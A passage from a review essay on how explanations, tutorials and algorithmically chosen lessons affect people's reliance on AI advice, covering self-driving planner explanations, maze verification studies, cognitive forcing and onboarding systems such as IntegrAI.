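In the first, the car kept stopping just before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver assumed the zone was the reason, but the screen indicated "Close to another vehicle", and cars were parked nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them and switched self-driving back on, the rating fell and the car drove on.

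In the second, the car kept braking beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The rating for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place.

In the third situation, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the rating for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

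The cyclist case is the best argument here for computed explanations over tutorials, because the screen showed a fault that had not yet caused a visible mistake. Linja's method starts with failures and surprises that users have noticed, and a driver who saw the car stop for a cyclist would have had nothing to report.

The other two cases are closer to the exploration that Klein and Mueller recommend. The screen suggested a cause, and people tested it by changing one thing, either the distance to the parked cars or the presence of the cone. The results could also go into a tutorial, for example as a rule card warning that the car can get stuck near parked vehicles.

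These tests can't show how often such a screen helps, because Kenny and colleagues chose to describe situations where it had helped. They also included no driver without the screen for comparison. The planner was also unusually prone to mistakes. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), written by a Motional engineer who co-led the research, describes it as an earlier experimental version with notable gaps.

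The driver's lower speed around the cyclist is the study's closest measure of reliance, but it is hard to score. The extra caution was sensible because only the backup system had prevented a collision. But the car as a whole had made no mistake, so a researcher who counted only its right and wrong actions might call that caution underreliance.

### Online tests of the driving explanations

Kenny and colleagues then simulated the three situations online for 120 people. One group received CW-Net's explanation and the other received a generic one of similar length. Everyone rated how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken idea, for instance that the cone had made the car brake.

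Average agreement was 3.37 with the CW-Net explanation and 5.46 with the generic one. The effect size was 1.58, about twice the conventional threshold for a large effect. Ratings varied much more in the CW-Net group, with a standard deviation of 1.63 against 0.89, so some people probably held on to the mistaken idea despite the explanation.

The question was close to a comprehension test, because someone who has just read that the planner detected a stopped vehicle has an obvious reason to doubt that the cone was responsible. The participants didn't have to decide when to take over, and the generic explanation was a weak baseline.

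The published version has stronger tests of prediction. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes online studies based on real driving situations from Las Vegas, in which the explanations significantly improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that one study involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and that another analysed data from 99 people. The second study compared the concepts with information about speed and steering, a fairer baseline than a generic message, and found that the concepts also improved predictions of surprising events.

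A person drove the car during the public-road recordings, so these studies don't show whether the explanations help someone supervise the planner while it drives. According to The Rundown, nobody has established that the system reduces crashes, and the project's own website acknowledges that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. A driver who is still interpreting a figure such as 35 per cent may brake too late.

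### What people prefer

Exposing a system's errors can also make people uncomfortable. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) gave 39 passengers in a driving simulator either specific or vague explanations. They became more anxious when specific explanations exposed errors in what the car had detected. Linja's students trusted the Tesla less after a lesson about its failures, so tutorials and computed explanations may share this problem.

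It is also difficult to find one style of explanation that suits everyone. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, asked people to rate six styles in written scenarios. In one, an AI system refuses a retired woman a loan to renovate her home. The bank's chatbot could list every cause, or compare her with:

- herself in a hypothetical situation where the loan would have gone through
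- herself at an earlier time, when she would have got it
- someone else who did get a loan
- someone else whom the bank refused, either briefly or in full detail

Participants' ratings depended on the situation, their own characteristics and how much mental effort the explanation took. Comparisons with a different outcome were not generally the most preferred or the easiest to understand. This is not fully consistent with the Self-Explanation Scorecard, which ranks comparisons second from the top. However, the scorecard is about understanding a system, while these participants rated individual messages.

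The woman with the refused loan also has no advice to accept or reject, so the ratings do not measure reliance. Ahn and Alikhani summarise earlier studies of decisions, which had mixed results. Contrastive explanations improved decisions in a task about recognising emotions, but in another study they did not help people calibrate their trust in the AI. In medical diagnosis, more complete explanations increased trust in some studies and led to overreliance in another.

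### Explanations and accuracy

Before 2021, several experiments had found that people became more accurate when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, observed that these gains had appeared only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person working with the AI. An explanation can then raise people's scores just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often.

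They therefore chose tasks and questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation.

People and the AI did better together than either alone, but the explanations didn't add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The fictional meal app's "impressive explanation" follows the same pattern, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reported similar results.

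Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did no better than the confidence figure, which takes up one line on the screen and which nobody has to write. An experiment that compares a tutorial only with bare recommendations would leave out this simpler alternative.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In the table, a positive number means that people working with an AI did better than whatever they were compared with.

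| People with an AI, compared with | Effect size |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 |
| The better of the person and the AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, when the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |
| The same, when the person alone was better than the AI | 0.46 |

On average, people benefited from the AI's help, but an organisation would have done better to use the person or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. The AI's explanations made no significant difference. One possible explanation for the last two rows is that people who know a task well can better tell when to accept help.

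The meta-analysis measured performance rather than reliance. An average over so many tasks can also hide explanations that work well, and the experiments predate most research on today's language models. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an explanation will improve decisions just because it is accurate or people like it.

### When an answer is cheaper to check than to find

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, proposes that these results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the AI's answer. If checking the answer with the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, the person gains little from it.

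An explanation can help with a task such as solving a maze. Suppose an AI recommends one of several exits. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI also draws its route, the user can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, without needing to know how the AI works or how often it is right.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five studies with 731 people. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

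Suppose a participant earns 50 cents for the correct exit and values their time at 12 cents a minute, and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Solving the maze takes two minutes and always gives the right answer. Checking the AI's answer takes 15 seconds by following a highlighted line, or one minute by reading the same route as written directions. The check reveals an error 20 per cent of the time, and the participant then has to solve the maze, which adds 4.8 cents to the average cost of checking.

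| Strategy | Average bonus | Cost of time | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 40 cents | 0 | 40 cents |
| Solve the maze | 50 cents | 24 cents | 26 cents |
| Check the highlighted line | 50 cents | 7.8 cents | 42.2 cents |
| Check the written directions | 50 cents | 16.8 cents | 33.2 cents |

A participant who wants to earn the most for their time will check the line but ignore the written directions, although both describe the same route. In general, checking is better than accepting the answer if:

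*q* × (*v* − *s*) > *c*

Here *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *v* the value of a right answer, *s* the cost of solving the task and *c* the cost of checking. In the example, the left side is 0.2 × (50 − 24), or 5.2 cents, which is more than the 3 cents it costs to follow the line but less than the 12 cents it costs to read the directions. If the bonus rises to a dollar, the left side becomes 15.2 cents and the directions are worth reading too.

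In the experiments, people solving difficult mazes accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they saw explanations than when they saw only its recommendation. Explanations that were harder to use worked less well, and a larger bonus reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that some earlier studies may have found no benefit because their explanations didn't make the AI's answers easy enough to check.

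An explanation makes an answer easier to check, while a tutorial could help the user learn which answers to check. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 10 per cent of the time, the left side of the formula falls to 2.6 cents and even the highlighted line is no longer worth checking. But a user who has learned that the AI gets 30 per cent of mazes with a particular feature wrong still has good reason to check those, because for them the left side is 7.8 cents.

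### Explanations that don't settle the question

An explanation offers much less help with checking in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, where people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The software highlighted the words that had led to its label, but those words don't show whether the writer stayed at the hotel. Readers still have to judge the review as a whole. The highlighting nevertheless made people more likely to switch to the software's advice when it was correct, so an explanation can persuade people without giving them a way to check.

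Many explanations let people check only part of an answer. A user can compare the meal app's list of ingredients with the plate, but even if every ingredient is correct, the user still has to judge whether they add up to a fat content of 30 per cent.

This may help explain an awkward result from Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a list of ingredients did worse than people who saw four photographs of similar meals, even though the list seems easier to check. An accurate list could have made a wrong conclusion look sound. The verification account therefore needs to specify what people can check, because they can confirm the reasons without confirming the answer.

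The driving explanations have the same strength and weakness. A driver who looks through the windscreen can see at once when the screen shows a stopped vehicle that isn't there. When the screen correctly shows a nearby vehicle, the driver learns why the car stopped but still has to decide whether stopping was right.

Checking also takes more effort for some people than for others. A cook may tell avocado from apple at a glance, while someone else would have to taste it. Fok and Weld argue that many tasks don't allow easy verification. A doctor who receives a forecast of a patient's health in five years can check some of the facts behind it, but can't check the forecast itself until then.

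### Making people think first

A cheap check is useless if people don't make it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think before accepting advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They used cognitive forcing, which means changing a task so that people can't easily go along with the first answer they see. In their experiment, 199 people chose ingredient substitutions to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with help from a simulated AI. The forcing designs worked in three ways:

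- The person made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then change it.
- The person had to wait for the recommendation.
- The person saw the recommendation only after asking for it.

Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the recommendation and explanation immediately, but people still accepted some wrong recommendations on meals they would have judged better without the AI. In terms of the maze example, these designs make it less convenient to accept an answer without thinking, whereas a good explanation makes the answer easier to check.

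People gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might reject the most effective one. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy mental effort than to people who don't, so they may be least useful to the users most inclined to accept advice without checking it.

Schemmer and colleagues' answer-first procedure is one of the three forcing designs, so experiments that use it may find less overreliance than the same explanation or tutorial would produce in the workplace.

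Researchers who test a tutorial could include a group that gets no lesson but has to either answer before seeing the system's advice or wait for it. Neither requirement needs an author who has studied the system, and neither goes out of date when developers retrain it. If a tutorial reduces overreliance no more than a short delay does, a developer has little reason to pay for the tutorial.

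## Lessons selected by an algorithm

A tutorial costs much less to produce if software does the author's work. Researchers have built training in which an algorithm chooses the cases, and in one system a language model also writes the rules. Such training has features of both tutorials and computed explanations, because software generates the content but people study it as a lesson, with practice and feedback. Experiments on it can test whether teaching helps, but not whether a person has to write the lesson.

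### Errors that people can learn

Even when a system's errors follow a pattern, people may find it hard to learn. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "error boundary" for the line between the inputs a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They studied three things that might make this line easier or harder to learn:

- How simply can someone state it? "Wrong on small circles" is simpler than "wrong on small circles and on red squares".
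- How consistently do errors fall inside it? The system may get every small circle wrong or only 85 per cent of them, and it may also make errors elsewhere.
- How many features does each case have? Each extra feature, such as colour, adds to the patterns a person has to consider.

They tested this with a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin advised paid online workers on whether each object was defective. Players could accept the recommendation or press a button that worked out the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The rule for defects was random, so players could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. They saw the result after each choice.

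One player's record shows how slow this can be. Marvin was wrong about all small circles, which a tutorial could have stated in one sentence. The player learned to reject small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to reject those too. Only after another mistake on a small red circle did the player work out that colour didn't matter. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45.

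Players scored lower when the boundary had two parts instead of one, and generally when objects had more features. They did better when Marvin's errors were consistent. When Marvin made errors only inside the boundary, a growing share of players chose the best action as the game went on. When it was wrong on 85 per cent of objects inside the boundary and 15 per cent outside, the share stayed close to half.

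Caution may partly explain that last result. Outside the boundary, accepting a recommendation earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so players lost little by always pressing the button. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to filter out spam, so the results describe the more successful players. Such evidence is still scarce, and *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper published in July 2026, notes that little earlier research has compared patterns of AI error.

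Real errors can be much less consistent than Marvin's. For instance, few users would discover Linja's rule about open zeros on their own. Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers choosing between systems consider how learnable each system's errors are, even if this means giving up a little accuracy.

### Choosing the examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, wrote an algorithm that chooses the cases for a lesson. It relies on a simple model of the learner, based on research suggesting that people make decisions by recalling similar cases:

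1. Before the lesson, the person has some habit about when to defer to the AI, which means letting it answer.
2. Each example teaches the person to defer, or not to defer, on similar cases. The example's radius sets how similar a case has to be.
3. On a new case, the person follows the examples whose radius includes it, and closer examples count for more. If there are none, the person falls back on the old habit.

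The algorithm needs cases with known correct answers, the AI's answers to them, and an estimate of how often people get them wrong. It then looks for the example and radius that would most reduce errors. If *D* is the lesson so far, *z* a possible example and *γ* its radius, it chooses the pair with the lowest value of:

*L*(*D* + (*z*, *γ*)) = total loss over all cases for a learner who has studied *D* and (*z*, *γ*)

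If every error counts as 1, the loss is the number of wrong final decisions. The algorithm adds the best example to the lesson, recalculates, and repeats until the lesson is long enough.

Suppose users of the fictional meal app always accept its answers. The algorithm could draw a radius around any of four kinds of plate:

| Kind of plate | Plates | App wrong | User alone wrong | Errors avoided by not deferring |
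|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green cubes | 12 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Beetroot | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Stews | 15 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Dressed salads | 20 | 8 | 11 | −3 |

The algorithm chooses green cubes first. Suppose three of the four errors that the beetroot example would avoid are on plates that also contain green cubes. The green cubes example already prevents those three, so adding beetroot would avoid only one more error, and the algorithm chooses stews next instead.

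The algorithm never chooses dressed salads for a lesson because, although the app often gets them wrong, users do even worse on their own. A human author who ranked problems by frequency, as Linja recommends, would probably include them. Users who then rejected the app's answers would make worse decisions.

The algorithm can also apply a constraint that the table omits, requiring a minimum share of the cases within a radius to have the same best choice so that the lesson is consistent. Mozannar and colleagues prove that if all of those cases must have the same best choice, the algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the reduction in loss that the best possible set of examples would achieve. The guarantee covers only learners who behave as the model assumes.

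Simulated learners do behave like it. In a test with small photographs in ten classes, four examples raised their accuracy from 91.0 to 96.3 per cent, close to the maximum of 97.9. With 14 examples, though, a simpler method that covered the variety in the data did equally well.

Another simulation tested which information about people the algorithm needs. Learners ended up 6.9 percentage points below the best possible accuracy when the algorithm had no information about their habits, compared with 6.4 points when it had full information. The gap was 13.5 points when it lacked information about which cases people get wrong.

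### Letting learners write the rule

In the lesson for real people, the learner answers a question and then sees the correct answer and the AI's answer. The software then shows two similar cases, one just inside the example's radius and one at its edge, for which the best choices differ. It also lists words typical of the cases within the radius. Finally, the learner writes a rule about when to trust the AI and can look it up later.

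Mozannar and colleagues tested this with 150 online workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They had first analysed one of the best real systems for the task but found only a few small regions of error, so they simulated an AI instead. It was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest, which should be a fairly easy pattern to learn.

One group studied nine examples chosen by the algorithm. A second studied examples chosen by LIME, a program that generates explanations by highlighting influential words. In the test, people in both groups could leave a question to the AI but couldn't see its answer first. A third group had no lesson but could see the AI's answers. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely an answer's words match the correct answer.

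| | Algorithm's lesson | LIME lesson | No lesson, AI's answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions they left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |
| Share left to the AI | 55% | 45% | 49% |

The lesson made no real difference to the overall score, though the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. People who took the algorithm's lesson did better on the questions they answered themselves, so they seem to have kept more of the right ones. They were much worse at choosing which questions to leave to the AI. It scored 50.7 on the questions they left to it, which is within the margin of error of its overall average of about 46.7, the score expected if they had chosen at random.

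Only 25 of the 50 people in this group wrote correct rules, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Those 25 scored 62.8 overall and the other 25 scored 53.5, but careful people may be better at both writing rules and answering questions. Even the people with correct rules scored only 53.4 on questions they left to the AI. Someone who consistently followed correct rules would have scored close to 100 on the topics in the lesson, so many people evidently didn't use the rules they wrote.

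Mozannar and colleagues also chose the nine examples without any information about the workers' habits or abilities, so the experiment left out much of what makes the algorithm interesting. In the simulations, a lack of information about ability did the most harm. Learning showed no sign of spreading to the two topics the lesson hadn't covered. On those, taught people scored 70.9 and untaught people 72.9, though there were few questions on these topics.

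### Rules written by a language model

Half the learners had failed to find the right rule, so the next system, IntegrAI, wrote the rule for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. IntegrAI first collects data on people doing the task without the AI, then with the AI but without training. The second set of data records when people choose to use the AI's answer, so the algorithm can look for cases where their habits lead to mistakes.

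It looks for regions, which are groups of similar cases, and gives each one a rule to use the AI or ignore it. It searches for the regions with the largest gain:

gain = sum over the region's cases of (loss under the present habit − loss under the new rule)

A region must also be neither too small nor too large, and its gain must reach a minimum. As in the earlier method, the algorithm can require most of a region's cases to have the same best choice.

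Different users can therefore need different lessons from the same plates. Users who always accept the meal app's answers don't need a lesson on dressed salads. Users who always trust their own judgement on those salads make 11 errors where the app makes 8, so the rule "use the app for dressed salads" would have a gain of 3. An author who collected only the app's failures would be unlikely to write that rule, because it corrects a user's weakness.

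A language model then describes each region, starting from 15 cases inside it and 5 outside. The software checks the description by finding a case outside the region that seems to fit the description and a case inside that doesn't. It gives both to the model, which revises its description.

In one example, the region was empty highways at night, but the model's first description didn't mention that the roads were empty. After the software added a busy city street as a counterexample, the model eventually wrote about a "clear and uncongested highway". In another test, the model described a set of pictures containing apples as "fruit" when given only those pictures, and as "apple" when given others as well. The method gives the model the same kind of contrast that Klein and Mueller want to give learners.

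The training is similar to Linja's practice questions. People make a decision about a case and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then see the rule, how accurate people and the AI are in that region, and more cases from that region. Afterwards they repeat the lessons whose questions they got wrong.

### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested IntegrAI on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, the language model behind the original ChatGPT. When a case fell into one of IntegrAI's regions, some people also saw its recommendation to use or ignore the AI. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

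| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, no training | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| With IntegrAI training | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| With training and recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| With recommendations only | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| With simpler training | 80.4 | – |

On traffic lights, training raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points compared with using the AI without training. This was the only statistically significant improvement over that condition (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). The trained group's average was also higher than the average for people alone or the AI alone, but the team didn't test those differences.

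Training made no difference on the exam questions. The fall of about five points with recommendations alone was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.101). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the one-sentence explanations had already warned people, because GPT-3.5 often wrote that the question couldn't be answered. The AI was also about 20 points more accurate than people alone, which left fewer cases where ignoring it would help.

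The traffic-light result doesn't show that the written rules caused the improvement. The simpler training included practice and feedback, but it used regions from a different algorithm and had no descriptions. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that practice alone doesn't explain IntegrAI's success, because the simpler training didn't significantly improve accuracy. But the two kinds of training were only 2.2 points apart, with a standard error of more than one point on each average. Practice and feedback may have caused much of the improvement, as they seemed to in Linja's digit experiments.

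It is also unclear how far the training reduced overreliance or underreliance, because the study doesn't separate the use of right advice from the use of wrong advice. People pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5 per cent of images after training, compared with 16.5 per cent without it. With both training and recommendations, they pressed it on 66.5 per cent of images and were less accurate. During the task, people took 5.9 seconds per image after training, compared with 7.8 seconds without it.

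Everyone in the study, trained or not, had already read a card about the AI's accuracy, so the training had to improve on that. Some of the card's information was hard to use. According to the card for traffic lights, the AI was right on 62 per cent of images with one to four lights and 86 per cent of images with none. Someone trying to find out whether an image contains a light can't know which figure applies.

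The algorithm is not very good at finding true regions either. When the team planted known regions in simulated data, IntegrAI recovered them only slightly better than chance, scoring between 0.02 and 0.17 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In a separate test, following its rules exactly led to fewer errors than following rules from simple clustering on only two of four real datasets.

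### Descriptions beside the case

People can also receive this kind of information during the task, so they don't have to remember a lesson. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested behaviour descriptions, which state how an AI performs on a subgroup of cases. Here a person chose the subgroups. Software can calculate the AI's accuracy on each one, but in this experiment the researchers simulated the AI and set its accuracy themselves.

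In the experiment, 225 participants spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. They worked without AI, with AI, or with AI and descriptions. Each person saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one weak subgroup and one of five in another. In the hotel task, the weak subgroups were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

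On reviews and birds, people with AI and descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without AI, but not significantly more accurate than people with AI alone. On satellite images, the three groups did not differ significantly. People were already about 90 per cent accurate on these without help, so an AI that was right on 73 per cent of the cases could do little to improve their accuracy.

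The clearest benefit was on two species of woodpecker that the AI usually confused. People could tell them apart reasonably well by themselves, but did worse when they saw the AI's answers. They did significantly better with a description than with the AI alone. Most of the AI's answers in this subgroup were wrong, so this is fairly direct evidence that the description reduced overreliance.

The reviews show that a warning isn't always enough. If an AI chooses between "genuine" and "fake" and is right 20 per cent of the time, choosing the opposite is right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who reversed every answer in the weak subgroups and accepted all the others would have been right on 26 of the 30 reviews. Yet people did no better on those subgroups with descriptions than without them, and their overall accuracy stayed below the AI's own. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know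 what to do with the warning. A description could have included the instruction "for reviews like this, choose the opposite".

Cabrera and colleagues also suggest that marking the weak subgroups made people more willing to rely on the AI elsewhere. Their averages fit this, but the difference between AI with and without descriptions was not significant for ordinary cases in the bird task. The descriptions had no significant effect on trust, on how helpful people found the AI, or on whether they would use it again. Unlike in Linja's Tesla study, learning about the system's failures did not clearly reduce trust, though Cabrera's study had only about 25 people in each group and could have missed a small reduction.

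### Generated explanations of boundaries

Language models can also explain boundaries in ordinary software. In *Understanding on the Edge*, GPT-4.1 explained pairs of inputs, most of them found by a search program, using at most 150 characters per pair. For instance, it explained that one email address was invalid because it had two dots in a row.

Twenty-seven software professionals rated the explanations for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness. Of all ratings, 63.5 per cent were positive and 17 per cent negative. One explanation, about dates, contained something the model had made up. Its median rating for correctness was neutral rather than negative, so experts won't necessarily reject a false lesson.

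These boundaries show where an output changes, but not whether it is wrong. In the meal app, the same kind of search might find two nearly identical salads, one labelled "yes" and the other "no". Somebody would still have to measure the fat to find out whether either label was wrong.

### Data, cost and missing failures

The main difficulty with the algorithmic approach is that it needs cases with known correct answers. Mozannar and colleagues needed only 25 people to provide the data on human behaviour for the traffic-light task, but they could use a public collection of images with known answers. A hospital might have to wait years to learn which diagnoses were correct. The cases must also be new to the AI, or the lesson will overestimate how well the AI performs. Linja wrote her Tesla lesson in six weeks with no such data.

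Software has a clear advantage where the data exist. It can examine thousands of cases, measure how often a pattern holds, and run again after an update. It may also find failures that no user has reported. However, it can't explain the patterns it finds, whereas a human author can say that a car probably mistakes the kerbs for lane markings. That explanation may help a driver recognise the problem on a different kind of road.

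IntegrAI's algorithm has more difficulty with rare failures. In the tests, a region had to contain at least 1 per cent of the cases, so a mistake on one plate in 1,000 could not have its own rule. A developer can lower this limit and give dangerous errors more weight in the loss, but neither change helps if the data contain no examples, whereas a human author can write a warning after a single alarming report.

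Cabrera and colleagues suggest that users could report patterns they notice and vote on them, and that software could then turn the reports into up-to-date descriptions. This would bring in failures missing from the developer's data.

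## Experiments that compare or combine training and explanations

An experiment that varies both training and explanations can compare the two directly. With the fictional meal app, users could get the app's answers alone, with an ingredient list, after a tutorial, or with both the list and the tutorial. This two-by-two design can show whether the tutorial can replace the list and whether it adds anything to the list. It can also show whether the list changes how much the tutorial helps, which is called an interaction.

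The mushroom and logic experiments in the table have this design. In the second review experiment, everyone saw highlighted words, but only some people had training. The music experiment varied only the training.

| Task | What people learned | How long | Comparison | Outcome | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews without help (480 people) | Word patterns that a classifier uses | 10 examples, a list of guidelines, or both | No training | Accuracy | About 60% after each of five tutorials, two of them significantly better than no training |
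| Spotting fake reviews with highlighted words (480) | The same patterns | 10 examples | Highlights without training | Accuracy | Higher, with an effect size of about 0.45 |
| Picking mushrooms (410) | How the app's AI works | Basic information before the task | No lesson, with and without explanations | Correct decisions | None detected, though explanations helped |
| Answering logic questions (249) | The right answers and the reasons for them | 4 questions | No feedback, with and without highlights | Accuracy and reliance | None detected, and none for highlights |
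| Adjusting a music recommender (62) | How it chooses songs | 15 minutes | Basic instructions only | Understanding and satisfaction | Better understanding, but no detected difference in satisfaction |

Klein and Mueller propose teaching people where a particular system fails. None of the lessons in the table did that, so their results are only indirect evidence about the proposal.

### Teaching how a system works

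*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual mushroom hunt in which participants had to pick edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones. They had help from an app that ran a real image classifier. For each photograph, the app listed likely species with percentages and rated how edible the mushroom was.

Half of the participants first got basic information about how the app's AI worked. Independently of this, half saw each photograph with an explanation that combined a heat map with pictures of similar mushrooms.

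People who saw the explanations made more correct decisions, and their trust was more appropriate. Neither the lesson nor people's existing knowledge of mushrooms or AI significantly affected performance. With about 205 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.28, so it would probably have detected a fairly modest benefit from the lesson.

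The team dropped the lesson from its later studies, according to its *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*. It repeated the explanation part with 328 visitors to an art festival, who searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations again led to more correct decisions but this time had no significant effect on trust.

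These results are better for computed explanations than those of Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations did no better than a confidence figure. Everyone on the mushroom hunt saw percentages, and the explanations still helped. The pictures of similar mushrooms probably accounted for most of the benefit. Festival visitors said they had mostly looked at those, and a third study, with 501 people, found them more helpful overall than the other kinds of explanation it tested. People can compare the caps and stems in a picture with those of the mushroom they are identifying, which makes the app's answer easier to check.

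The lesson contained nothing comparable, because a general account of how an image classifier works is the same whether the classifier is right or wrong, so it can't help people tell which is the case. It can change how willing they are to follow advice overall. But someone who becomes more cautious about all advice will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, which raises relative self-reliance and lowers relative AI reliance.

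General caution may still help people who can judge the task well themselves. Chiang and Yin (2022) trained people in machine learning literacy. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), the training reduced overreliance among people who were good at the task and didn't affect reliance among those who were bad at it.

A longer and more specific lesson can improve people's mental models. For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio service that chose songs and let listeners correct it, for instance by telling it to prefer garage rock or avoid the 1980s. All 62 participants had 15 minutes of instruction in using it. About half then had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it measured the similarity of two artists and where it got the words that described them.

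Participants answered six multiple-choice questions about how to get the result they wanted, and said how many of the four options they could rule out. Kulesza and colleagues combined the answers into one score:

score = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 1 to 4. Someone who was always certain would score 24 if every answer was right and −24 if every answer was wrong.

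The people who had the longer lesson scored significantly higher straight afterwards and again five days later. Everyone used the radio at home in between, but neither group's average score changed significantly. The people without the longer lesson still became more confident that they understood the system, rating their confidence at 4.5 out of 7 on the first day and 5.25 on the last. By then they were about as confident as the people who had the longer lesson.

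These listeners learned little about the radio's reasoning in five days of use, though they became more comfortable with what they already believed. Tullio and colleagues similarly found that office staff learned little in six weeks about how their display worked. Letting users explore a system may therefore not be enough to teach them how it works.

The better mental models had less effect on how much people benefited from the system. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the songs. People whose scores improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in answers. The radio also gave no computed explanations. Because whether a song suits someone is a matter of taste, the experiment can't show whether understanding a system helps people reject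 its wrong advice.

### Teaching people to read the highlights

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) taught people to spot fake hotel reviews. They used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half written by online workers who had only imagined a stay. A linear support vector machine, the type of classifier Linja used for digits, correctly classified 86 per cent of reviews not used to train it.

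The classifier had learned patterns that most readers would miss. For example, a review that contains the word "Chicago" is more likely to be fake, because people who invent a stay tend to name the city, whereas real guests would mention specific places. Lai and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn such patterns before starting the task.

One tutorial listed guidelines from earlier research, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives. In others, the learner guessed whether each of ten example reviews was fake, then saw the right answer, the classifier's answer and the ten words that most influenced the classifier. Words were red if they pointed towards a fake review and green if they pointed towards a genuine one.

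In the first experiment, people had no help from the classifier during the test. Those who had taken a tutorial were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Only the guidelines and a set of randomly chosen examples did significantly better than no training. Examples that an algorithm chose to cover the important words, or to repeat them at intervals, did no better than the random ones.

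People's opinions of the tutorials were a poor guide to which ones improved accuracy. The tutorial with both guidelines and examples had the highest share of people who called their training useful (90%), but the group that received it was not significantly more accurate than untrained people (p = 0.10).

A laboratory study with 16 graduate students suggests why the lessons achieved so little. The students who had only the guidelines said there were too many to remember and wanted to look at them during the task. All 12 who saw examples were puzzled about why particular words counted as signs of a fake, and seven of them resorted to memorising words or matching patterns. This supports Linja's advice that a rule should be short and come with a likely reason.

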